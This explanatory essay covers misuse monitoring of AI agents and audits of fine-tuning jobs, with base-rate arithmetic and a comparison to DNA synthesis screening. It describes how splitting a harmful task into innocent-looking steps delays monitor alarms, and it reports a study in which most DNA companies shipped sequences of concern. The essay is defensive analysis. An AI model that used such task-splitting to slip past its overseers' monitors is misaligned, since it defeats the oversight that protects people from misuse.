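Monitors may also raise the alarm at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. When a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, the best monitors were good at detecting that something was wrong, but all of them were poor at raising the alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. An alarm raised after the agent has sent stolen data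 to someone is not much use.

Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors a false-positive rate of up to 10%. That limit is reasonable in a benchmark where harmful cases are common, but in real use it could produce 1,000 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless conversations.

### What a flag is worth

The auditing agent's false-positive rate is much lower, but harmful fine-tuning jobs are presumably very rare. The table applies Egler and colleagues' figures to 10,000 jobs, using assumed numbers of harmful jobs.

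| Harmful jobs (assumed) | Harmful jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 6 | About 100 | About 5% |
| 100 | About 56 | About 99 | About 36% |

If 10 jobs are harmful, the audit's flags are right about as often as alerts from banks' software lead to a report, which is about 4% of the time. If the true false-positive rate were 5%, the audit would raise about 500 false alarms, and only about 1% of its flags would be right.

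The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. If *s* is the share of harmful jobs that the audit flags and *f* the share of honest ones, then:

odds after a flag = odds before × (*s* ÷ *f*)

Here *s* ÷ *f* is about 56, so a flag is strong evidence. It raises odds of 1 to 999 to about 1 to 18, which justifies a closer look but not a ban.

A pass is much weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds that a job is harmful by (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *f*), or about 0.44, so they fall by only a little more than half.

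### What knowing the customer adds

Information about the customer can change the estimated odds that a job is harmful before the audit begins. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9,000 of the 10,000 jobs come from established, verified organisations and include two harmful ones, while the other 1,000 come from new customers with little history and include eight. The audit would flag about 91 jobs from the established group, of which about one would be harmful. It would flag about 14 from the new customers, of which four or five would be harmful. A provider with only one reviewer could therefore start with the flagged jobs from new customers.

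Using customer information to sort people into risky and trusted groups helps only if a larger share of the risky group's jobs is harmful, and banks' record with this kind of screening is not encouraging. Someone with a stolen identity would also be placed in the trusted group, so the provider should still audit every job.

On these figures, using a lower threshold for the riskier group would gain very little. Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% would catch an extra 0.3 harmful jobs among the 1,000 and flag about 40 more honest customers. The provider would do better to spend the money on repeated audits or on talking to the customers it has already flagged.

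Due diligence seems most useful in those conversations. If the protein dataset came from a university laboratory that studies inherited disease, a short exchange could clear up the agent's mistake. The provider would have to question only about 100 of 10,000 customers, rather than ask all of them to justify their work in advance.

Identity verification also limits repeat attempts. A harmful job has about a 44% chance of passing one audit. If attempts were independent, a person who could keep opening new accounts would have an 82% chance of getting at least one job through in three tries. A provider that recognises the person can stop them after the first flag, without keeping their data. Microsoft, for example, stores only the verdict on each fine-tuned model.

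The audit, in turn, supplies evidence that no identity document contains: what the customer is actually training.

### DNA makers and the two checks

Companies that make synthetic DNA have been advised for more than 15 years to screen both their customers and the sequences they order. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but a few DNA sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. The draft US guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (Federal Register, 2009), recommended that a company screen the customer, then the sequence, and ask further questions if either raised concerns. If the answers didn't resolve those concerns, the company could consult the government. The final version followed in 2010, and *Safety by design* describes it as voluntary.

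Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested DNA synthesis screening in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. With law enforcement's knowledge, they placed orders with 38 companies for pieces of DNA from a pandemic virus and a toxin. Each piece was legal to sell, but screening that followed the guidance should have detected it. The customer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a non-profit without a laboratory.

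Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped the DNA. Only one of them asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work, and it asked about the toxin but not the virus. Weeks after law enforcement was supposed to have spoken to the companies, the researchers placed new, undisguised orders with eight of them. All eight shipped, and none verified the customer's identity.

The test can't show how many companies failed to notice the sequences and how many noticed but didn't ask. Several members of an industry group that screens voluntarily told the researchers that they had detected the sequences and shipped them because they were legal. Some added that they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they held up legal orders to ask questions.

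So better detection alone would not have stopped those orders. A fine-tuning provider could have the same problem if its audit flagged a paying customer and no rule required the provider to act. Legal duties may help. Edison and colleagues report that after France's rules on DNA fragments received publicity in 2024, more companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including free ones they had previously turned down.

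DNA companies also can't see when a customer divides an order among several of them. This is less of a problem for closed models, because a customer can't train half of a model at one company and half at another. But the customer can still take a rejected job to a different provider, which won't know the job was flagged unless the companies share that information.
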